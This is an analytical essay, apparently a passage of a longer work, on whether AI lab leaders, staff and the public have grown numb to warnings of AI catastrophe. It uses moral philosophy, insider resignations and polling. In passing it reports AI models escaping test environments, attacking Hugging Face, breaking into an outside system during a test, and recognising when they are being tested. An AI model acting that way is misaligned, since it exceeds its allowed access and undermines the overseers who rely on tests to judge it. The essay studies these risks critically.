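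Clara and Ruth behave the same way for three years. Then the testers find against both of them, twice. Clara has to stop or publicly break her promise. Ruth made no promise, so she can look at the same results and sincerely decide that they don't yet convince her. She may still stop because she is reluctant to go on, but nobody could have predicted whether she would from what she had said, and she might not have known herself.

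Clara has chosen a good finding to stop on, because it tests her reason for building. If she builds because she is more careful than her rivals, that reason is gone once she no longer is. A promise to stop when her models became dangerous would have fitted her reasoning less well, since her rivals' models might be just as dangerous and stopping would leave the field to them.

Clara could still cheat. She could have picked a finding she never expected to see, or testers who depended on her for money, or she could rewrite the promise a week before the results. The promise is worth most if other people choose the testers and she can't change the terms alone. But unlike Ruth, she has worked out when the wrong would stop being necessary. Williams values reluctance because it helps people notice that point.

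### A confession that costs nothing

Walzer says that a politician's willingness to acknowledge and bear his guilt is the only evidence he can offer that he is good. Bearing guilt is harder than acknowledging it, and Walzer's discussion of firing squads suggests a way to tell whether someone bears it.

Armies sometimes load some of a firing squad's rifles with blanks and don't tell the men which, so that each can think he may not have killed anyone. Walzer has no objection if the execution is just, because the trick spares innocent men a painful feeling. But one of the men might believe the prisoner is innocent and take part anyway, for some overriding reason. If the blanks comfort him, Walzer says, his belief was not morally serious.

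In a race, every lab chief can take similar comfort in telling herself that the fatal model will probably be someone else's. Confession may comfort her in the same way. If she feels better after telling an interviewer that the situation is terrible, and then changes nothing, she resembles the soldier who was glad of the blanks.

A confession acknowledges a moral remainder but is not itself one. Walzer cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's suggestion that what remains after a justified wrong may be a duty to make reparations. Such a duty holds whether or not anyone feels it, so a confession that involves no sacrifice can't show that the remainder has gone. It may show that the leader has stopped taking it seriously. A single confession is weak evidence of that, since she may not have had time to make amends. Years of confessions from a leader who had chances to make amends and took none would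 be much stronger evidence.

Keeping quiet about dirty hands would not be better, because a politician who conceals them also stops citizens from holding him to account, which is a second wrong. Richard Bellamy, whose view Nick and de Wijze summarize, argues instead that democratic politicians should conceal their dirty hands so that citizens keep faith in liberal democracy.

### What a penalty would require

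Walzer wants a definite penalty for a definite crime, with society having a say in it. One early example in his essay comes from Basil the Great, a fourth-century bishop. Basil did not regard soldiers who had killed in war as murderers, but he thought they should perhaps stay away from communion for three years.

A penalty for endangering humanity would have to come before any disaster, since extinction would leave nobody to impose it. It would also make sense for the penalty to take away what the leader gains from the wrong. Walzer suggests denying power and glory to the greatest liars in politics. By analogy, a lab chief might give up most of the fortune she stands to make and let outsiders halt her work. To repair the harm, as de Wijze asks, she might pay for defences against the misuse of AI, including her rivals' AI. These sacrifices would also make her more believable when she says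 that someone worse would build the AI if she didn't, because she would have less to gain from thinking so.

Several philosophers reject punishment for dirty hands. Nick and de Wijze report Neil Levy's argument that leaders in such cases had no genuine chance to act morally and so don't deserve blame, and Tamar Meisels's view that it is wrong to punish people for what we would have wanted them to do. Both objections are weaker against a lab chief, because she chose to enter the race and much of the public never wanted her to. Peter Digeser opposes forgiveness because it could let politicians pass off immoral acts as necessary too easily. He recommends ongoing suspicion of what governments do, which the public could extend to AI companies without a new law.

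A penalty that fell only on leaders who confessed would do harm, because scrupulous people would leave or keep quiet and people without scruples would win the race. Williams feared this kind of selection. The penalty would therefore have to apply to every lab, which in practice requires a law.

Leaders can also come to treat a penalty as a fee. If paying makes a leader's hands clean, a rich company could pay, build the next model and pay again, and its leaders might become less reluctant each time. Walzer wants the moral stakes to be very high, so that people go on valuing the rules they break, and money would be a poor penalty for that reason. If the penalty instead gave other people the power to stop her, a lab chief could not so easily treat it as a fee, because they would decide whether she built the next model.

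## Whether leaders and staff have gone numb

The experiments on warnings and wrongdoing tested students, shoppers and online volunteers, so evidence about people in the labs comes mostly from what they have said and done. Much of it dates from September 2026, when one researcher's resignation led several senior colleagues to say publicly what they believed. These colleagues were plainly afraid, but it is harder to tell whether their fear much affects what their companies do.

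### What to look for

Someone inside a lab would need different evidence for each kind of numbing. If feeling had dulled, longtime staff would talk about the danger more calmly than new recruits, and the fifth model to break out of a test would alarm people less than the first. To find a lowered estimate, she would compare the odds a colleague gives now with those he gave two years ago, and ask what had changed his mind. To find a loosened standard, she would search old release decisions for a test result that once delayed a model and no longer does. To find out whether conduct still responds to the estimate, she would need a record of both.

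Outsiders have little evidence about whether leaders and staff have gone numb. No published study appears to have followed the same lab employees over time and asked how worried they are or what odds they give. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) describes a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in general. The typical respondent put the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. When the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI, the figure was 10%, though it should have been lower, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Since answers are this sensitive to wording, small changes in anyone's figure would be hard to interpret even if somebody did follow lab employees over time.

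The closest evidence on whether staff have gone numb comes from reporters. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* says its journalists had talked with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and that these people sounded "increasingly spooked and concerned". This is evidence against numbing because it describes concern growing over time. But it is the journalists' impression, and frightened employees may be more willing than calm ones to talk to a reporter.

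### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in a thread on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years researching pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure the companies were under, but did not call it fake. He also said that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build this kind of AI.

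Coxon claims that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030 or so. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. People who had gone numb would instead keep repeating alarming statements after they had stopped feeling afraid. If Coxon is right, a calm interview is a poor guide to how worried an executive is.

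His second claim is that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think nobody else will act responsibly. Neither group, as he describes them, has become habituated. OpenAI's staff never took in the danger, so they had no response to lose, and Anthropic's staff still feel the danger but carry on. The Anthropic case is closer to one in which the estimate no longer affects what people do.

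Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger gave his own odds of more than 10% and wrote that the company was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team there that works on overseeing models, said in a personal capacity that researchers only have methods that can "nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". On 13 September, Dario Amodei said on CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's account of the episode.

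Marks's remark that the most senior people are generally the most concerned is the most informative of these. If repetition dulled people, the reverse should be true, since most senior people have lived with the odds for longest. That may be because senior people see unreleased models and hear about incidents first, or because a company like Anthropic promotes people who worry. Marks was also giving an impression, and he didn't say how many people he had in mind. Even so, his remark is some evidence against the idea that the labs have simply got used to the danger.

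### How good a witness Coxon is

Critics seized on how briefly Coxon had worked at Anthropic. He told the reporter for Axios' *Scoop* that he had been there for four months. The blogger paddo cites a report that he joined in July, which would mean about two months, and mentions critics who say six weeks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized the AI industry, thinks Coxon's talk of extinction by 2030 is absurd but defended him on this point. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) says people spread lies about Coxon's time at Anthropic and notes that Coxon had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

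Marcus accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at the labs think, and not as an authority on whether they are right. This seems the correct way to use his testimony. On that basis he knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic, but it is the Anthropic half of his account that insiders confirmed. The OpenAI half has had less support. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written two days before the thread that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", so at least one very senior person there had taken them in. (Coxon was describing the staff as a whole, and may still be right about most of them.)

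More fundamentally, a few months is too short to observe anyone going numb. Coxon could tell that his colleagues at Anthropic were afraid in the summer of 2026, but he could not know whether they had been more afraid in 2023.

Other doubts concern the publicity. According to paddo, sceptics found that The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread, and that three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. Later that month Pirate Wires, a technology news outlet, reported that a public relations firm with many clients in AI safety had booked his interviews, although he had insisted he wasn't working with any outside organization. The report relies on unnamed sources. SmokingJoe (2026) reposted it on a discussion forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

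It is normal to plan publicity for a warning you want people to hear. If Coxon denied having help that he did have, that would count against his candour and would be a reason to trust his unsupported claims a little less. But Hubinger, Marks and Benton were describing their own workplace, so his publicity arrangements don't affect the reliability of what they wrote.

### Earlier warnings from inside

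Several others had left before Coxon. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. A year later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead the company's alignment research, resigned amid disputes about safety. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril".

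These people's complaints differed. Leike described a loosened standard at OpenAI, which in his view had stopped giving priority to its safety processes. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried that it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". A count of departures hides this difference between the two best-known resignations.

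In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg reports that the signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Nolan puts the number at more than 1,300, perhaps because people went on signing. The letter is better evidence than any resignation about the people who stayed. But signing it was a mild act, since the signers were asking someone else to do something, and an employee risks little by signing what the founders have signed. The views of the employees who didn't sign are unknown.

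All this is harder to interpret because the letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment. A model attacking a real company is a much stronger stimulus than another conversation about p(doom), so it could have revived a response that had faded through habituation. Staff could therefore have been numb in the spring even though they were alarmed that summer and autumn. Sam Altman's public statements grew milder up to 2023, but by September 2026 Axios was listing him among the OpenAI leaders who said AI was entering a frightening phase. That fits this pattern, but it also fits his having changed his mind when the evidence changed. If the incident only revived a habituated response, the alarm should be weaker after the third or fourth incident of the same kind.

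Coxon's own interview contains one hint of habituation. He said that models recognizing when somebody is testing them, once science fiction, is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". This is a serious warning sign because a test is less informative if the model knows about it, and the people who work with such models every day might stop noticing. Coxon did notice, though, and the difficulty of monitoring these models was part of why he quit.

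### Why frightened people carry on

People may keep building something they fear for several reasons, each with different implications. They may have become habituated to the danger, so it no longer moves them to act. The most worried people may have left or never applied, leaving a staff that was always fairly comfortable. They may want everyone in the race to stop but continue because they expect their rivals to. Or they may have sincerely concluded that the world is safer with their lab in the race than without it. Critics add a fifth possibility, that the professed fear is marketing.

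| Explanation | Private fear | Stated odds over time | Who leaves | What the lab does if rivals slow down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Fades the longer people stay | Steady, or lower for no stated reason | Hardly anyone, over the danger | Carries on |
| Departure of the most worried | Steady in each person, lower on average | Steady in each person, lower on average | The most worried | Carries on, with few staff objecting |
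| Lock-in by the race | High | Move with the evidence | People who can't bear to take part | Slows down too |
| Sincere calculation | High or low | Move with the evidence | People who stop believing that their lab lowers the risk | Slows down too, if it trusts the rivals |
| Marketing | Lower than public fear | Higher when the lab needs money | Nobody, over the danger | Takes the rivals' customers |

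Average concern about catastrophe can fall at a lab because employees get used to the risk or because the most worried ones leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 employees put the odds of catastrophe at 40% and the other 900 put them at 10%, for an average of 13%. If the 100 worried employees resign, the average falls to 10%, although nobody has become habituated or changed their mind. A yearly survey of the whole staff would show concern fading in either case, so researchers would have to follow individuals, including those who leave, to tell the two causes apart.

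Some worried staff have resigned, but departures can't be the full explanation. Hubinger, Marks and the signers of the July letter are worried and have stayed. If worried people left steadily, those who remained longest should be the calmest, which again is not what Marks reports. Some people who leave one lab join another. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and moves like his may help explain why Coxon found the danger better understood at Anthropic.

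The Next Web describes the episode as "not hypocrisy but a trap", in which everyone involved believes the risk is real and nobody believes they can stop alone. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure, which is lock-in, and fear of "less responsible" competitors, which is usually part of the calculation. The same person can have both motives. But a lab that relies on the calculation, like the hypothetical Clara, should stop once it is no more careful than its rivals, while a lab that is merely locked in would keep going.

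Governments can be locked into the race as well. On the day Coxon resigned, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him alongside lab leaders who felt unable to restrain themselves on their own and were asking governments to impose restraint.

Amodei has given the fullest version of the calculation. He writes that Anthropic's founders believed the overall risk from AI would be lower with their company than without it, partly because it could set an example that other companies would have to follow. He calls this a "race to the top". For example, when a candidate takes a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies become much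 more interested in the practice.

This mechanism is believable, and rivals did publish safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one. But Amodei also concedes that the example works best if Anthropic is the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic has to race to superintelligence in order to race to the top, so it draws its rivals into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate.

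To settle the matter, Anthropic would need to estimate how much worse things would be without it. AI leaders are often asked for their p(doom) but hardly ever for this estimate, which matters more to the decision. It can also change without anyone noticing. A researcher could keep her odds of catastrophe at 20% for years and justify each new model by thinking a little worse of her rivals. Coxon described something like this to Axios, saying that there was "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped people justify pushing ahead.

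The best test of these explanations would be to see what a lab does when its rivals slow down, but nobody has been able to run it properly. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its work on frontier models, and Nolan reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their incidents. But on 8 September OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a much more powerful model on 28 August, so no rival would think it had slowed down.

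### The charge that the warnings are marketing

When the warnings returned to the news in September, both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. The blogger Sebastian Benthall pointed out the coincidence, though he grants in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026) that the worry is old and helped motivate many of the labs' founders. Critics usually charge that saying a product might destroy the world makes it sound powerful and therefore valuable. They add that strict rules would benefit the companies already in the lead.

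Marcus thinks there is good reason to believe that people at some of the labs mean their warnings about AI. But he argues that a decade of these warnings has made the labs richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time somebody says AI will kill everyone. He doesn't show that the warnings caused the investment, and investors had other reasons to invest. Still, he is right that a warning can be both sincere and profitable, and a person who profits from a warning has less reason to notice that it isn't changing anything.

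The theory that AI labs warn of catastrophe as marketing is a poor account of what their staff believe. If it were right, staff would sound more frightened in public than in private, but Coxon reports that they sound more frightened in private. He also resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by raising the company's value, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. A company trying to impress investors would hardly want its head of alignment research to announce that it has no plan for controlling its future products.

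Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has a better argument for suspicion. He says that technology companies have long said one thing while their lobbyists did the opposite, and he points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. This gap between words and conduct doesn't show that the fear is fake, because the researchers who voice it seldom direct the lobbyists. Marketing may still help explain which warnings a company repeats, and when.

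### Fear without much effect

All this is strong evidence that feelings haven't dulled, at least among the people who spoke up and at least since the summer of 2026. There is also little sign that people have lowered their estimates. Nobody in the September episode said their odds had come down, and several said they had become more worried, although hardly anyone in a lab has given the same kind of odds often enough to compare. The evidence on standards is mixed. Leike's complaint and Anthropic's narrowed security rule both suggest some loosening, but Anthropic tightened its standards when it decided to cut off internet access during its tests.

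Leaders and staff can be afraid and still show the last kind of numbing. On Sunday 6 September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had released its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, three days earlier, and had begun training a more powerful one nine days earlier. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, admitted to Axios that week that the company also had no formal policy for telling the public about serious incidents. Ball had warned that a "genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act".

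Pachocki was not being hypocritical, since he also argued for voluntary slowdowns and binding rules, and "for much longer" allows for one more model. But the phrase will always allow for one more, so a chief scientist can be as frightened as anyone at the lab and still keep the schedule he would have kept without the fear.

From outside, a lab that has stopped acting on its fears looks the same as one that is only waiting for its rivals. Lock-in is one of the things that can stop a lab from acting on its own risk estimate. Whether lock-in or numbness is the cause matters for the remedy, even if the difference may seem academic to someone whose life is at risk. An enforceable agreement would free a lab that was locked in, but it would do much less for one whose leaders no longer cared about the risk, because they would look for ways around it.

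### Amodei's change of mind

Amodei is the best case for checking whether a leader still responds to the risk. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he criticized people who had called for "extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them" when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024. Eight months later, he argued that the industry had to slow down.

Amodei explains the switch by arguing that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two for that work could greatly reduce the risk. Besides the OpenAI incident, he was swayed by the speedup in AI progress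 since about the start of the summer, which came mainly from AI helping to build its successors.

This is evidence that he has not gone numb. He took an incident at a rival company, in which nobody was hurt, as a reason to change a position he had defended for years. NASA's managers, by contrast, saw worse damage to their own boosters than they had predicted and found reasons to keep to the schedule.

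The strength of this evidence depends on what else was pushing him. Staff, including some of his co-founders, had asked for pacing in July, and his essay came out four days after Coxon's thread. He may have been following his employees and the public as much as his own estimate, in which case he is only as alert as the people around him. He also had less to lose than it might appear. He writes that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is easier to want than a slowdown in which a lab loses its lead.

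The government was hostile at first. On 14 September President Trump rejected the call for guardrails and singled out Amodei by name (Phillips, 2026, *Trump unloads on tech titans pushing for slowdown on emerging industry*). Washington later moved closer to Amodei's position. By his account, a White House accord on superintelligence recommended that the whole industry take steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and the United States and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

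Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it up, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment work. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable.

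On 13 September, paddo complained that Amodei shared Coxon's diagnosis but rejected his remedy, a possible temporary ban on improving capabilities, so agreeing with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was fair at the time, but Anthropic's six-week delay has made it out of date. Amodei says that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, Anthropic gave up nearly half of it without waiting for an agreement. The delay is also evidence against the strict form of lock-in, in which no lab can slow down at all by itself.

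Outsiders have reasons not to make too much of the delay. They have only Anthropic's word for when the training would otherwise have begun, and Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after the company's shares went on sale. Better security for the weights also protects Anthropic's most valuable property. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

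The 14-day wait looks short compared with Anthropic's own record. One of its models broke into an outside system during a test in January 2026, and the company didn't find out until August, months after a 14-day wait would have ended.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He has said that Anthropic would delay the training run again if it needed to, so Anthropic would decide whether a delay was needed.

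## Whether the public has stopped listening

The biggest public reaction so far to a warning of AI catastrophe came in September 2026, more than three years after Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the danger. If the public had got used to these warnings, each one should have moved people less than the similar one before it. Opinion polls have changed less dramatically. The share of Americans who worry that AI will end the human race fell by ten points between early 2023 and late 2024, but was back near its starting point by April 2026, five months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

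### Three resignations

Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg. Mrinank Sharma's post about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days, and Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, put the count at over 150 million two days after he posted. If Coxon had not posted, people might have mistaken the drop from Leike to Sharma for habituation.

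Neither the drop nor the surge is strong evidence. Sharma's figure covers two days, while Leike's may cover much longer. Leike had also helped lead a well-known team at the company behind ChatGPT, whereas few people outside the field had heard of Sharma. X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, even if the user scrolls past, and it can count the same person more than once. People who share a post to mock it also add to the total. A post's reach depends on the platform's algorithm and on who shares it early. Coxon also began a round of media interviews the day he posted.

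The political response is better evidence, because politicians who endorse a strange idea risk looking foolish. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's thread, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Axios reported that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had proposed banning superintelligence and was gathering senators for a briefing.

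Lichtenberg writes that none of the earlier departures and open letters drew such a quick response from both parties. That may be true of each one individually, but governments did react to the warnings of 2023. That autumn, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, and President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation resulted from his election, not from voters losing interest in extinction risk, but it shows that a burst of political interest does little to guarantee lasting policy.

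### Why Coxon's warning spread

Coxon may have got through because people who still worked at Anthropic said in public that he was right. Most earlier warnings came from people who had already left a lab or from chief executives who were raising money. Axios says Coxon's warning became "vastly more explosive" once Evan Hubinger backed it.

This would fit dishabituation only if the new warning also made people notice the old ones again. Researchers would have to check whether people now pay more attention to familiar warnings, such as Dario Amodei's 25% estimate, than they did in 2025.

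Another explanation is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People judge a danger partly by how easily it comes to mind, so each mention makes the danger seem more plausible, which leads to more mentions. Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the reaction doesn't make Coxon more credible than Hinton.

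People can also copy each other for sensible reasons, in what economists call an information cascade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone has a private hunch about whether AI is dangerous, and that hunches are right two times out of three. Anna and Ben each follow their own hunch and say they are worried. Carl's hunch is that AI is safe, but two hunches against one make danger twice as likely as safety, so he says he is worried too. Dana realizes that Carl would have said this whatever his hunch was, so she learns nothing from him and says she is worried for the same reason he did. Everyone after her can reason the same way, so a million people could say they are worried on the basis of two hunches.

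Kuran has also studied how people hide opinions they think will hurt them, until enough others speak up. A senator who had privately worried about extinction for years might have kept quiet to avoid sounding like a crank. Once Cruz and Sanders had both spoken, she could speak too. If this is what happened, public talk changed a great deal in September while private belief changed little. That would fit the anonymous polls, which showed plenty of concern before then.

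Many Americans were already angry with AI companies for other reasons. Lichtenberg reports that three polling efforts found opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, Gallup and Economist/YouGov polls both found that at least 71% of people opposed having one in their area, which made data centres less popular than nuclear plants. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Someone who blames an AI company for her power bill has an extra reason to share a post accusing it of risking her life. But this anger can't explain why Coxon's thread caused a panic and the lab employees' letter in July didn't.

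Forlini's simpler explanation is that OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face. Before that summer, people who warned of AI escaping control were describing something that might happen. If the attack changed people's minds, they were responding to evidence, and it would be wrong to call their response a fad.

All of these explanations could be partly right. The attack and the support from serving staff best explain why the reaction came in September, and the anger over data centres helps explain why so many people were ready to listen. A cascade probably accounts for much of the reaction's size, since the evidence was not a hundred times stronger than in February.

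### The same question since 2023

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It has since repeated the question in nearly identical words, with samples of about 1,100 to 2,000.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
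| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The first half of the series is what habituation would predict. Concern had slipped a little by YouGov's November 2023 poll, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that it was down to 36% a year later. But the first poll came less than two weeks after a famous open letter asking labs to pause, so concern may have been unusually high then. People may also have worried less in 2024 because they heard fewer warnings; Sam Altman, for example, had stopped talking about extinction.

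The second half is harder to reconcile with habituation, because concern about extinction rose while the warnings continued. YouGov (2025) found that it rose from 37% to 43% in three months. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who expected AI to harm society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, so some of those who say they fear extinction may be expressing a wider dislike of AI. The further rise in concern about extinction to 45% in YouGov's spring 2026 survey is well within the margin of error.

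People who follow AI most closely are more worried about it than others, whereas they should be the least worried if repeated warnings dulled concern. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never did. In late 2024, the figure was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 13 points above the average. This evidence is only suggestive, since using AI is not the same as hearing warnings about it, and some people may read up on AI because it already worries them.

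### September 2026

Polls taken after Coxon's thread show that many people are worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and most wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

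The two polls used different wording and answer options, so the 28-point gap between YouGov's 45% and Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't measure a rise in concern. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to agree with than YouGov's question about the end of the human race. YouGov also let people say they were unsure, and 18% did, while only about 2% gave Quinnipiac no answer. Among people with an opinion, YouGov's figure would have been about 54%.

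A question Quinnipiac had asked before allows a fairer comparison, although it is about daily life, not extinction. In April 2025, 44% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. According to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), this had risen to 55% by March 2026. At the end of September, after three weeks of headlines about human extinction, it was 53%. Answers to Pew Research Center's long-running question have also changed slowly. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, the same share as in 2023.

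YouGov has also compared answers to its extinction question by ideology. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Habituation doesn't easily explain why concern rose sharply among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, but politics probably does. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in mid-September, shortly after the Republican president dismissed the calls for guardrails.

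People's response to a warning also depends on who gives it. The message-testing firm Engagious (2026) told people that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Someone who rejects a warning because of who gives it still hears it, and repeating it less often would not persuade them.

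Polls taken within three weeks of a shock can't show whether the concern will last. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) is well placed to find out. It asked a panel the same core questions about AI in February and March and again in June and July, and it recruits its panel by random sampling, whereas YouGov's members sign themselves up. If Annenberg repeats the questions in 2027, it will have measurements from well before and well after the September panic.

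### Worry, likelihood and priority

People can worry about something they think is unlikely. A parent may put the chance of a house fire at one in a thousand and still check the stove every night. Answers to "How concerned are you?" reflect both how likely people think an event is and how terrible they think it would be, so pollsters need a separate question about likelihood.

Pollsters have varied their wording when asking whether AI could end humanity. In April 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. In October 2025, 53% told Yahoo News and YouGov that it was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The questions are similar enough to suggest a rise, but they differ too much to measure it. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*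 (2026) takes its headline figure from a Politico poll of 13 to 15 September. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that 17% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain and 46% called the risk large or moderate, which adds up to the same total.

Answers like these are not careful forecasts. In the 2023 poll, 70% of respondents thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 25% said the same about an alien invasion. None of the questions gave a date, so a respondent could have been thinking of next year or the year 3000. Comparing these answers with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would be unwise.

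In early summer 2026, a poll by The Argument, an American magazine, found that about a quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. So most of the voters who thought extinction was likely ranked at least two other issues above AI. This looks like the strongest sign of numbness in any of the polls, though there are other explanations. Voters may put prices first because they think a politician could do something about them, or they may have answered the extinction question without much thought.

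The Argument's staff also warn against assuming that an issue the public ranks low will stay low. Before the Supreme Court overturned the right to abortion in 2022, polls gave little sign of how badly the issue would hurt Republicans afterward. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, one of the staff, fears that it would take a crisis for the public to make AI a priority.

Chatbot use is weak evidence that the public has grown numb, because one person who gives up chatbots makes extinction no less likely. The blog SmarterArticles describes it as strange that people read about their possible extinction and then open a chatbot to draft an email. In the Yahoo poll, 85% of chatbot users found the tools at least somewhat helpful. Support for rules is a better test of numbness, since only governments could make all the labs slow down. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards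 even if the standards slowed the companies down. Engagious found that people supported the six policies it tested whether or not they worried about catastrophe. People who feel little dread can therefore still press politicians to act, if they care enough to vote on the matter.

### Do extinction stories distract from other harms?

Some critics complain instead that stories about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as spreading bias and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, people read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe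 but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

In the polls, misuse of AI worries more people than extinction or AI acting by itself. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 63% of Americans were very concerned about fake video and audio, and 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race. Even in late September, 52% told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting by themselves, while 33% said the opposite.

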